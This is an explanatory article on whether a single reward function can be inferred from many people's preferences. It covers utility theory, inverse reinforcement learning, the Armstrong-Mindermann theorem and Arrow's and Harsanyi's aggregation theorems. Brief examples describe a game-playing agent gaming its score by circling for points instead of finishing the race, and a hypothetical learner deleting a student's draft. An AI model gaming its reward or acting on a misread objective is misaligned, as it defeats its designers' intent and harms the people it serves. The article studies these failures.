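# Inferring a Single Human Reward Function from the Preferences of Many People

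## What a single human reward function would be

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, or to every response an AI system could produce, with higher numbers for better ones. Engineers build or train the system to make that number high. A single human reward function would be a rule that reflects the preferences of many people, perhaps everyone alive. If the numbers were right, a capable machine could pursue them better than people can, and people would get more of what they care about. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can get the numbers right and whether it is worth trying. The first question belongs to economics, voting theory and moral philosophy as much as to machine learning.

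Few researchers expect to write the rule down from scratch. Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that good behaviour depends on tacit knowledge and on small trade-offs that people make but cannot state. People are also far better at recognising an acceptable answer than at defining one. Researchers therefore usually collect human choices or judgements and fit a function to them.

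### Rewards, utilities and preferences

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. It learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation and may choose among actions at random with set probabilities. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt, and the policy gives each possible response a probability. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an artificial player trained on the racing game CoastRunners. Its developers wanted it to win races, but the reward function they gave it was the game's score. The policy it learned was to go round in circles collecting points, and it never finished the race.

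A utility function, like a reward function, assigns numbers to outcomes, but its numbers represent preferences that an agent already has. A person has a utility function if her preferences are orderly enough. An AI system gets its reward function from its designers, or from a procedure they chose.

Ordinal preferences only rank the options from worst to best, while cardinal preferences also contain the distances between them. The difference matters when there is risk, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One coin toss leads to an outcome numbered 2 or 4, and another leads to an outcome numbered 0 or 5. The first toss looks better because its average is 3 and the second's is 2.5. But if the numbers record only an order, the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10, which would raise the second toss's average to 5 and make it look better,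 even though the preferences are the same. An AI system seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so a merely ordinal reward function could not guide most of them.

We can measure the distances between a person's options by asking her about gambles. If she likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

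In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theorem on this procedure. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: for any option that lies between a worse one and a better one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
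- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which of them is better.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, which gives each prize a utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by the prize's probability.

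The theorem does not fix the zero point or the unit of u. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok moves to 4, but what she would choose stays the same.

This freedom is harmless for one person but becomes a problem when there are two. Suppose two people share the holiday ranking and the same 3/4. One may be thrilled by Cardiff while the other finds it only the least dreary of the three, and no choice between lotteries, over holidays or anything else, would reveal the difference. Comparing or adding their utilities therefore requires a further assumption that can't be inferred from their choices.

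A complete reward function ranks every possible outcome correctly, so that it would be safe to maximise without further human correction. Its designers would have to settle every comparison between outcomes, including very hard ones. The encyclopedia's example is a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a perfectly rational person may have no preference between these, not even indifference, but a complete reward function must still rank them.

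### Three aims that share a name

"Learning what people want" can mean fitting annotators' judgements on a task, recovering one person's values, or finding a single reward function for humanity that is safe to maximise. These are very different projects, and success at one is weak evidence that the others can succeed.

An annotator is a person who judges AI responses to produce training data, typically by picking the better of two. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a function that scores responses, and then train the AI system to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model succeeds if training against it yields a system whose answers people approve of, whether or not it captures what the annotators want from life.

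Recovering one person's values means finding out what she wants overall, including in situations she has never faced. Her behaviour is only evidence of what she wants, and some of it will be misleading because people make mistakes.

A single reward function for humanity has to combine many people's values and still lead to good outcomes when a powerful system maximizes it. Being roughly right may not be enough, because, as Gabriel points out, maximizing an almost-right objective can be disastrous. He distinguishes between minimalist alignment, which means tying AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoiding unsafe outcomes, and maximalist alignment, which means trying to find the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. A complete reward function would be a form of maximalist alignment.

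Ambitious value learning is the attempt to recover values, whether one person's or humanity's. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defined it in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximise. AI researchers often use "utility function" for a machine's objective too, and Shah adds that the choice of term matters little as long as the function can depend on the whole history of events. The function has to capture "what humans care about", so that a system that optimises it well can do better for people than they could do for themselves. A perfect imitator, by contrast, would only match the people it copies. Shah's definition applies as easily to one person as to everyone, but it doesn't include a method for going from one person's values to everyone's.

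Shah considers the idea only as a candidate solution to what he calls the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour one would want from an AI system without worrying about how to compute it. He therefore assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data. The data may even include what a person does in an arbitrarily elaborate simulated world, with false memories of her earlier life. These assumptions remove many practical problems, such as a system that acts on its estimate of the function before the estimate has settled, or a learned function that fails when circumstances change. They leave open whether the data would identify the right function, and behaviour alone does not identify it even for one person. Shah thinks the aim is difficult and probably the wrong one.

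It is also unclear whether such a function exists. In the discussion under Shah's essay, a reader objected that a person who had lived a different life would have different values, so observing her in many simulated lives could never yield one consistent function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to think the whole framework is doomed, though one might start from the person as she is now, including her memories. He also offered a minimal definition, which ranks all possible sequences of actions, takes the best, and looks for a function that makes it optimal. This makes it fairly easy to show that a function exists, but all the difficulty now lies in the ranking. Another reader found the new definition as obscure as the "true utility function" it replaced.

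In *ambitious vs narrow value learning*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two kinds of value learner. A narrow learner picks up its user's current subgoals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. Unlike a narrow learner, an ambitious learner might try a wildly different plan to serve the user's deeper values. It could keep pursuing its user's goals after their death, and if humanity vanished, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. To do this, it would need answers to questions for which people have no answer or several conflicting ones, such as how to weigh one's own welfare against that of others, which creatures matter, and how many people there should be. Christiano thinks there is unlikely to be a unified notion of "what I want" in many of these cases.

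The narrow aim is easier, but it may not be enough. Christiano concedes that a sufficiently clever machine will make long-term plans that no person would have thought of, and that helping people correct errors they can recognise does not extend to such plans. He hopes that some of the goals people hold most firmly, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems or coming to understand better what they want, are narrow enough to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider reward learning unsuitable outside narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to trade their values off on one scale.

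But narrowness is a matter of degree. As the domain widens from one person's calendar to any question that anyone might ask a chatbot, a method for narrow tasks begins to require much of what the ambitious aim requires.

### The steps from people to an objective

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides the process of deriving a machine's objective from people's values into three parts: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the results). Measurement and aggregation each involve more than one decision, and a learned function must also cover cases that nobody has judged, so a fuller list has six steps.

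1. Decide whose preferences count. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers ignores everyone else, although a faster style can mean more pollution for all. Baum cites a finding that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency by 13% per mile. Children raise the same question, and about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. So do future generations.
2. Decide what counts as evidence. Purchases, clicks, answers to a questionnaire and judgements after long reflection can all point in different directions. Gabriel lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those that show in choices), ideal preferences, interests and values as separate things an AI system might follow.
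3. Infer each person's utilities from the evidence. This takes an assumption about how choices relate to wants, for instance that people mostly pick what they prefer and err at random.
4. Put the utilities on one scale. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come without a common zero or unit, so somebody has to supply both. A method that uses only rankings can skip this step, at the price of discarding how strongly people feel.
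5. Combine them. Adding is one rule and counting majorities is another. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, typically starts from rankings, though some of its models allow cardinal utilities.
6. Extend the result to unseen cases. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three extensions: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the annotators in the sample to the wider population. Even with one person there is what *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the value generalization problem, that human values seem too complex to predict from limited information. The remedy it proposes is to explain many of a person's values as means to more basic ones.

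Working systems combine some of these steps. RLHF, for example, does several at once when it fits one reward function to everyone's answers, which makes it easy to forget that the steps involve decisions.

Baum argues that designers cannot leave the machine to decide who counts or how to count them, because any process for deciding this needs a rule to start from. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that a collective procedure moves the moral questions to a different place, often one where they are harder to see. The argument shows that designers must choose a starting point, but not that all starting points are equally arbitrary. Gabriel proposes looking for principles fair enough that people with different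 moral beliefs would endorse them on reflection.

### A running example

An AI system must choose one of three options, A, B or C, for a group of 100 people. Fifty-one of them rank A first, B second and C last. The other 49 rank B first, C second and A last. The table gives two sets of utilities that would produce these rankings.

| Group | Ranking, best first | Case I: utilities of A, B, C | Case II: utilities of A, B, C |
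|---|---|---|---|
| 51 people | A, B, C | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 |
| 49 people | B, C, A | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 |

Both cases have the same rankings. We assume that all 100 people's utilities are on one scale, so 0.5 represents the same amount in both groups.

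## Why behaviour does not determine one person's reward function

To combine the utilities of 100 people, researchers first have to find out the utilities of each person. They usually infer these from the person's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed ordinary reinforcement learning. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for the reward function behind it.

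### From behaviour to reward

An algorithm of this kind needs a list of the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and the probabilities with which each action leads to the next situation. It also needs her policy, or at least a sample of her actions, and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how her policy depends on her reward function. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) say that most algorithms use one of three models. Under optimality, she always takes an action with the highest long-run reward. Under causal entropy maximisation, she trades reward off against keeping her behaviour random. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. The number β measures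 how reliably she chooses well, from choosing at random at β = 0 to almost never erring at a very high β.

Suppose one of the 51 people who rank A first has the Case I utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. With β = 10 she would pick A about 73% of the time, B about 27% and C almost never. With the Case II utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 she would pick A more than 99.9% of the time. So if the model is right, how often she mistakenly picks B shows how close it comes to A in utility. But a person with β = 1 and utilities of 10, 9 and 0 would produce exactly the same percentages as in Case I, so choices reveal only β multiplied by the differences in utility.

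A worse ambiguity is that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives Ng and Russell's condition for a reward function to fit optimal behaviour. In every situation, the person's action must lead on average to situations at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If the reward is zero everywhere, all situations are equally valuable, so the condition always holds. Mario Martin makes the same point in his lecture slides and calls the problem ill-posed. Any other constant reward works as well as zero. Early algorithms got round this by choosing, among the reward functions that fit, the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The algorithms' designers chose that rule, and nothing in the person's behaviour supports it.

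Other ambiguities do little harm, because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Three changes to a reward function have this property: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a bonus for entering a situation and removing it on leaving (adjusted for discounting), and shifting reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ only in these ways. The restriction to a given environment matters for a complete reward function, because a person's behaviour does not constrain the reward of events that have probability zero in her environment, and a powerful machine might make such events possible.

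### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

All of this assumes that the behavioural model is correct. But people have systematic biases, so an algorithm that doesn't know how rational a person is must infer her rationality and her reward function together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour cannot determine both. The argument has three premises.

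1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality, her biases and her errors.
2. The machine observes only the policy, π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the evidence if the planner, given R, produces π. The machine may even know π perfectly, for every situation, so that watching her longer would teach it nothing.
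3. The machine knows nothing in advance about the planner, which could be any function from reward functions to policies.

For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that maps that reward function to π, because a planner may ignore its input and always produce π. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Researchers can in principle remove many of the older ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in many different environments, but more environments do not help when the planner is unknown. The possible harm is also much greater. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann carry over an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that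 it cannot rule out.

They single out three compatible pairs that are obviously wrong and very easy to construct. The table also shows what a machine would do if it adopted each pair's reward function.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the most reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing what she does already, mistakes included |
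| Indifferent: follows her policy regardless of reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the least reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing what she does |

Suppose that the person from the group of 51 really has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 and always picks the best option on offer. A more troubling alternative reverses both parts of this description, so that her utilities are −1, −0.9 and 0 and she always picks the worst option on offer. The reversed description predicts all her choices correctly, but a machine that relied on it would give her C, the option she likes least.

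### Why simpler explanations are no better

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner cannot solve this problem by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do. That preference usually makes inference possible despite results of this type, and it would seem to rule out the contrived, reversed story in which a woman who keeps choosing A is trying and failing to get C.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table come close to that minimum because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as "return zero" or "take the maximum". The reversed pair has only two more minus signs than the original,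 so the true reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, in which operations like negation and finding a maximum are short, though how short they must be is a matter of intuition. Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the result still holds for the three pairs when the measure includes running time, if planners can read the source code of reward functions. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero, while penalising only complex planners favours the other two pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would still allow mixtures of the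 bad pairs.

They also argue that a sensible pair, one that matches human judgement about what is rational, is more complex than the bad ones. It has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment that they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must include such effects and classify them as errors. People disagree about what counts as an error, between cultures, within one culture, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so the classification adds information that the policy lacks. This argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. The case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its reverse would be almost as simple.

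Choosing a reward function therefore requires something other than simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone cannot supply. They see this as an instance of Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The assumption can be simple. "People mostly do better than chance at getting what they want" would rule out the reversed pair, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The theorem rules out inference without any assumptions but doesn't show how many are necessary, and Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest ones might be enough, given enough data.

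### The easy problem that stays hard

Paul Christiano had earlier reached a similar view in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He makes the problem as easy as he can by giving the machine unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open.

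His reason is that accurate prediction, the usual standard of success in machine learning, is no use here, since the lookup table already predicts perfectly. To do better than a perfect imitator, a machine must distinguish the parts of her behaviour to keep from the mistakes to discard. A model of her errors is therefore essential, but a learner cannot get one by improving its predictions, because a prediction of what she will do is equally good whether or not the act is a mistake.

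Existing models of error are crude. In most, people act rationally apart from some random noise, whereas Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a messy set of evolved processes. A principled answer to what the brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same difficulty for theories that treat biases as a sensible use of limited brainpower. These theories might explain many errors away, but only by assuming that people's goals roughly match what evolution optimises for. Christiano suspects that cognitive science, if it advances far enough, will show that the question was badly posed.

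He thinks the method can work in a narrow domain, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. A machine can learn to drive from one place to another this way, but he doubts that it could learn to design a city or run a company.

### What happens when the error model is wrong

Every practical algorithm has to assume some error model, and no model of people is exact, so it matters how much harm a wrong one does. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that explained her behaviour by a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that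 she could do it again.

They tested whether an algorithm could learn the biases from data. The 12 demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried positive or negative rewards. One demonstrator was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations and inferred the rewards. They then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also measured how often each algorithm predicted the demonstrator's actions in grids with the walls moved. The table gives the results for the optimal demonstrator and its noisy version.

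| What the algorithm assumed | Reward earned: optimal / noisy demonstrator | Actions predicted: optimal / noisy demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator is optimal | 87.3% / 8.5% | 61.3% / 56.7% |
| Demonstrator is noisily rational | 73.9% / 90.7% | 59.8% / 60.5% |
| Planner learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 86.9% / 91.4% | 62.0% / 60.9% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 88.5% / 91.3% | 63.6% / 60.8% |
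| Planner and rewards learned together, from scratch | 2.6% / 2.6% | 72.4% / 67.1% |

Assuming optimality was disastrous even when the demonstrator was merely noisy. Learning the planner was safer, and the two successful versions earned 89.5% and 86.4% of the maximum over all 12 demonstrators. But both relied on a normative assumption. One was given the true rewards for most of the tasks, and the other started by assuming that the demonstrator was nearly rational. The algorithm without any such help learned practically worthless rewards, yet it predicted actions better than every other method for all 12 demonstrators. Christiano's argument would lead one to expect this result, and someone who looked only at predictive accuracy would probably not have noticed the failure.

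The successful versions also performed less well because their flexibility depended on a neural network that planned only approximately. For the six demonstrators without noise, an exact planner that assumed optimality earned more reward than either version. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need some knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. They experimented only on simulated agents, whose true rewards they knew.

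Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a very wrong reward function. When the possible actions form a continuum, then for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a hypothetical person who differs from the model as little as one likes and would most likely have produced exactly those observations. Yet the squared error between this person's true reward function and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible. The person departs from the model only at the actions the machine observed.

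Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist. They also prove that if behaviour responds smoothly to reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward function is at most 2/c times the average error in the human model, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition means that an option which loses favour as the reward changes in one direction never regains it. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never makes her prefer vanilla. Many natural biases seem to satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Even where it holds, the guarantee can be weak. For a person with false beliefs about the effects of her actions, their bound on the model error contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the weight on the next step's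 reward relative to the present one's. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000.

In their experiments, however, small errors in the model of a simulated player led to small errors in the inferred reward. This held in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft on to a landing pad. They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played. But the unknown reward in this game was a single number, the position of the pad, and everyone knew what the players were trying to do. Hong and colleagues also assume that perfect knowledge of the person's planner would identify one true reward function. Their results support Christiano's view of narrow domains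 but provide little evidence about a person's values as a whole.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot without changing how policies are ranked, and two reward functions with very small values can be numerically close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance that first removes differences that don't affect the ranking, so two functions at distance zero rank policies identically. When a noisily rational model of behaviour is exactly right, the learned reward function is at distance zero from the true one, but they find that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

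Their earlier paper describes which mistakes a model can tolerate. A model that would identify the reward function well enough if it were correct can tolerate a departure exactly when the resulting behaviour is what the model would predict for an equivalent reward function. By this test, a wrong value of β is harmless if one cares only about how policies rank, because a more reliable person behaves like a less reliable one whose rewards are all scaled up. For most human biases, no one knows of an equivalent reward function that would account for the behaviour in this way. Both groups accept that small errors can be ruinous, but they disagree about how typical the bad cases are. No experiment has settled this for people whose goals the experimenters don't already know.

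Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward function than rational behaviour does, if the observer knows the person's bias. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her behaviour reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but an observer can't safely infer which reward is larger from her choice without knowing that she is an optimist.

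Work from 2025 has described the problem more precisely but has not solved it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when a person does not behave as the model assumes, the fitted reward function is still well defined but may not be that person's own. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity to an agent's beliefs about how the world works and examines what range of actions remains possible when an observer cannot determine those beliefs.

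### Other ways to find out what someone wants

People constantly infer each other's goals and mostly agree, even though behaviour alone does not determine those goals. If a stranger pats his pockets outside a locked door, observers assume that he is looking for his key rather than that he enjoys patting his pockets. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who succeed at this must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. This is encouraging because it means that workable assumptions exist and that a machine might be able to use them. Armstrong's later proposals start from this idea. But people who agree about the stranger may still disagree about whether someone who gives up a career for a religious order is making a mistake, and an ambitious value learner would have to decide such cases too.

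A machine could also ask a person what she wants. Her answers are evidence, and often better evidence than her actions, but the theorem applies to them too. Christiano's lookup table already includes every answer that a person would give to every question. Saying "I want A" is more behaviour, and it is compatible with a planner that makes her lie or makes her wrong about herself. To learn from her words, a machine must assume that she is usually sincere and usually right about what she wants. That assumption is much weaker than a full theory of human error and is enough to exclude the reversed pair, but it is less reliable on harder questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with details as trivial as question order.

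The theorem concerns only what an observer can learn from a person's policy, so it does not rule out learning more from the process that produces their behaviour. Two people might behave identically through different processes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. She decides to stay in. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same move. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure and see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which reward function she had.

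In the example, the steps of the procedure have labels such as "estimate from cards", but the activity in a brain has none. Somebody would have to establish that one pattern of activity represents the chance of winning and another represents wanting to win, and philosophers have long struggled to say what makes an internal symbol mean one thing rather than another. Brain data could rule out many candidate explanations, and might show that some biases come from a process separate from the one that ranks outcomes. Somebody would still have to judge whether the ranking process counts as what the person really wants, since she might side with the other process.

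## Adding up the utilities of many people

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and knew every person's utility function, they would still need a rule for combining the functions. The most familiar rule uses only rankings and puts one option above another if most people do. This works in the running example, where 51 people prefer A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C, so the group's ranking is A, B, C.

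### Aggregating rankings

Majority voting can also fail to produce any ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard three-voter example.

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the paradox in 1785. No reward function can represent these majorities, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

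In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. Condorcet and his successors had studied particular rules one by one. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules met them all:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
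- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, so it does not matter where anyone puts C.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and more than one person, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting violates social ordering. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, violates independence.

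A designer can escape the theorem by giving up one of the conditions. Unrestricted domain is the easiest to give up in a narrow task. If the options lie along a line, like the settings of a thermostat, and each person likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, majorities cannot form a cycle. But a complete reward function has to rank every possible outcome, and human disagreements are unlikely to all lie along one line.

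Independence is more controversial. Arrow wanted a rule that people could choose before they knew anyone's preferences. The designers of an AI system are in much the same position, because they choose a training method before the annotators have judged anything. Independence requires the rule's results for different possible sets of preferences to agree in a certain way. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes changed, we would want a new ordering but have no reason to want it to resemble the old one.

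The theorem applies only to rules whose inputs are rankings. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, and that information about how strongly people feel would therefore be useless. His theorem shows that rankings are not enough for a rule that meets all five conditions, but it does not rule out combining the preferences of many people in some other way.

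The two cases in the running example have identical rankings, so any deterministic rule that uses only rankings must choose the same option in both. But B has a higher average utility than A in Case I (0.949 versus 0.51), while A has a higher average than B in Case II (0.951 versus 0.541). The rule therefore fails to choose the option with the highest average utility in at least one case.

### What comparable utilities add

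The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to cardinal utilities, under different assumptions about whether one person's utilities are comparable with another's. Without comparability, cardinal utilities don't help. Independence now requires the group's ranking of A against B to depend only on people's utilities for those two options. If each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, the ranking must also stay the same when we rescale one person's utilities and leave everyone else's alone. But rescaling can turn any two unequal utilities into any other two in the same order. For example, 0.9 and 1 can become 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. The group's ranking can therefore depend only on which option each person prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

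Arrow's impossibility result no longer applies if differences in utility can be compared between people. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) uses a 1977 theorem that makes this assumption. The group's ranking must stay the same if we add a separate constant to each person's utilities, or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number, but it may change if we multiply only one person's. The theorem keeps Arrow's other conditions but replaces non-dictatorship with the stronger condition of anonymity, which means it makes no difference who has which utility function. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to rank the options by the sum of everyone's utilities.

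So comparability takes us from no acceptable rule to a single one. The theorem does not explain where the common unit comes from.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a sum by a different route, which starts from risk and does not assume that utilities are comparable. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises of his aggregation theorem:

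1. Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries meets them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better for the group.

It follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where u₁ to uₙ are the individual utility functions and w₁ to wₙ are some set of positive weights.

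In the proof, we describe each lottery by a list of expected utilities, one for each person. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by the third premise the group is too. The group's value for a lottery therefore depends only on its list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities from the two. The group also maximises expected utility, so its value for the coin toss is the average of its values for the two lotteries. If the coin is biased, these averages are weighted by its probabilities. The function that turns lists into group values must therefore preserve these averages, and the only functions that do this are weighted sums, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The strict half of the third premise then lets us make every weight positive.

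Without that strict half, some weights can be zero. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) deliberately assumes even less, only that the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, so weights can also be negative. The group can then do the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent.

Together, the premises exclude any concern for how utility is distributed. Take two people and three outcomes. X gives them utilities of 1 and 0, Y gives 0 and 1, and Z gives 0.5 each. Suppose the group considers X and Y equally good. A coin toss between X and Y gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, as Z does, so the group must consider the toss and Z equally good. The toss is also as good as X, because X and Y are equally good, so Z can be no better than X. Someone who prefers Z because it leaves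 neither person with 0 has to reject one of the premises. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third premise, because equal prospects before the toss do not prevent an unequal result after it. Other critics doubt that a ranking of what is better overall has to obey expected utility theory.

Harsanyi's results do not conflict with Arrow's theorem. They use cardinal utilities, and *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012) classifies them as single-profile results, which means they concern one fixed set of preferences and involve no condition, such as Arrow's independence condition, that links different sets.

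The theorem also does not determine the weights. In the running example, no positive weights would select C, because everyone prefers B to C, but the choice between A and B depends on the weights. In Case II, each of the 51 gains 0.9 if the group chooses A over B, and each of the 49 loses 0.1. So A wins unless each of the 49 counts for more than about 9.4 times as much as each of the 51. Harsanyi's premises allow that ratio, or even a ratio of a million. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, use a stronger form of unanimity, which requires that whenever two separate groups agree on a comparison, the merged group agrees too. Under some technical conditions, each member's weight is then the same in every group, but it can still be any positive number.

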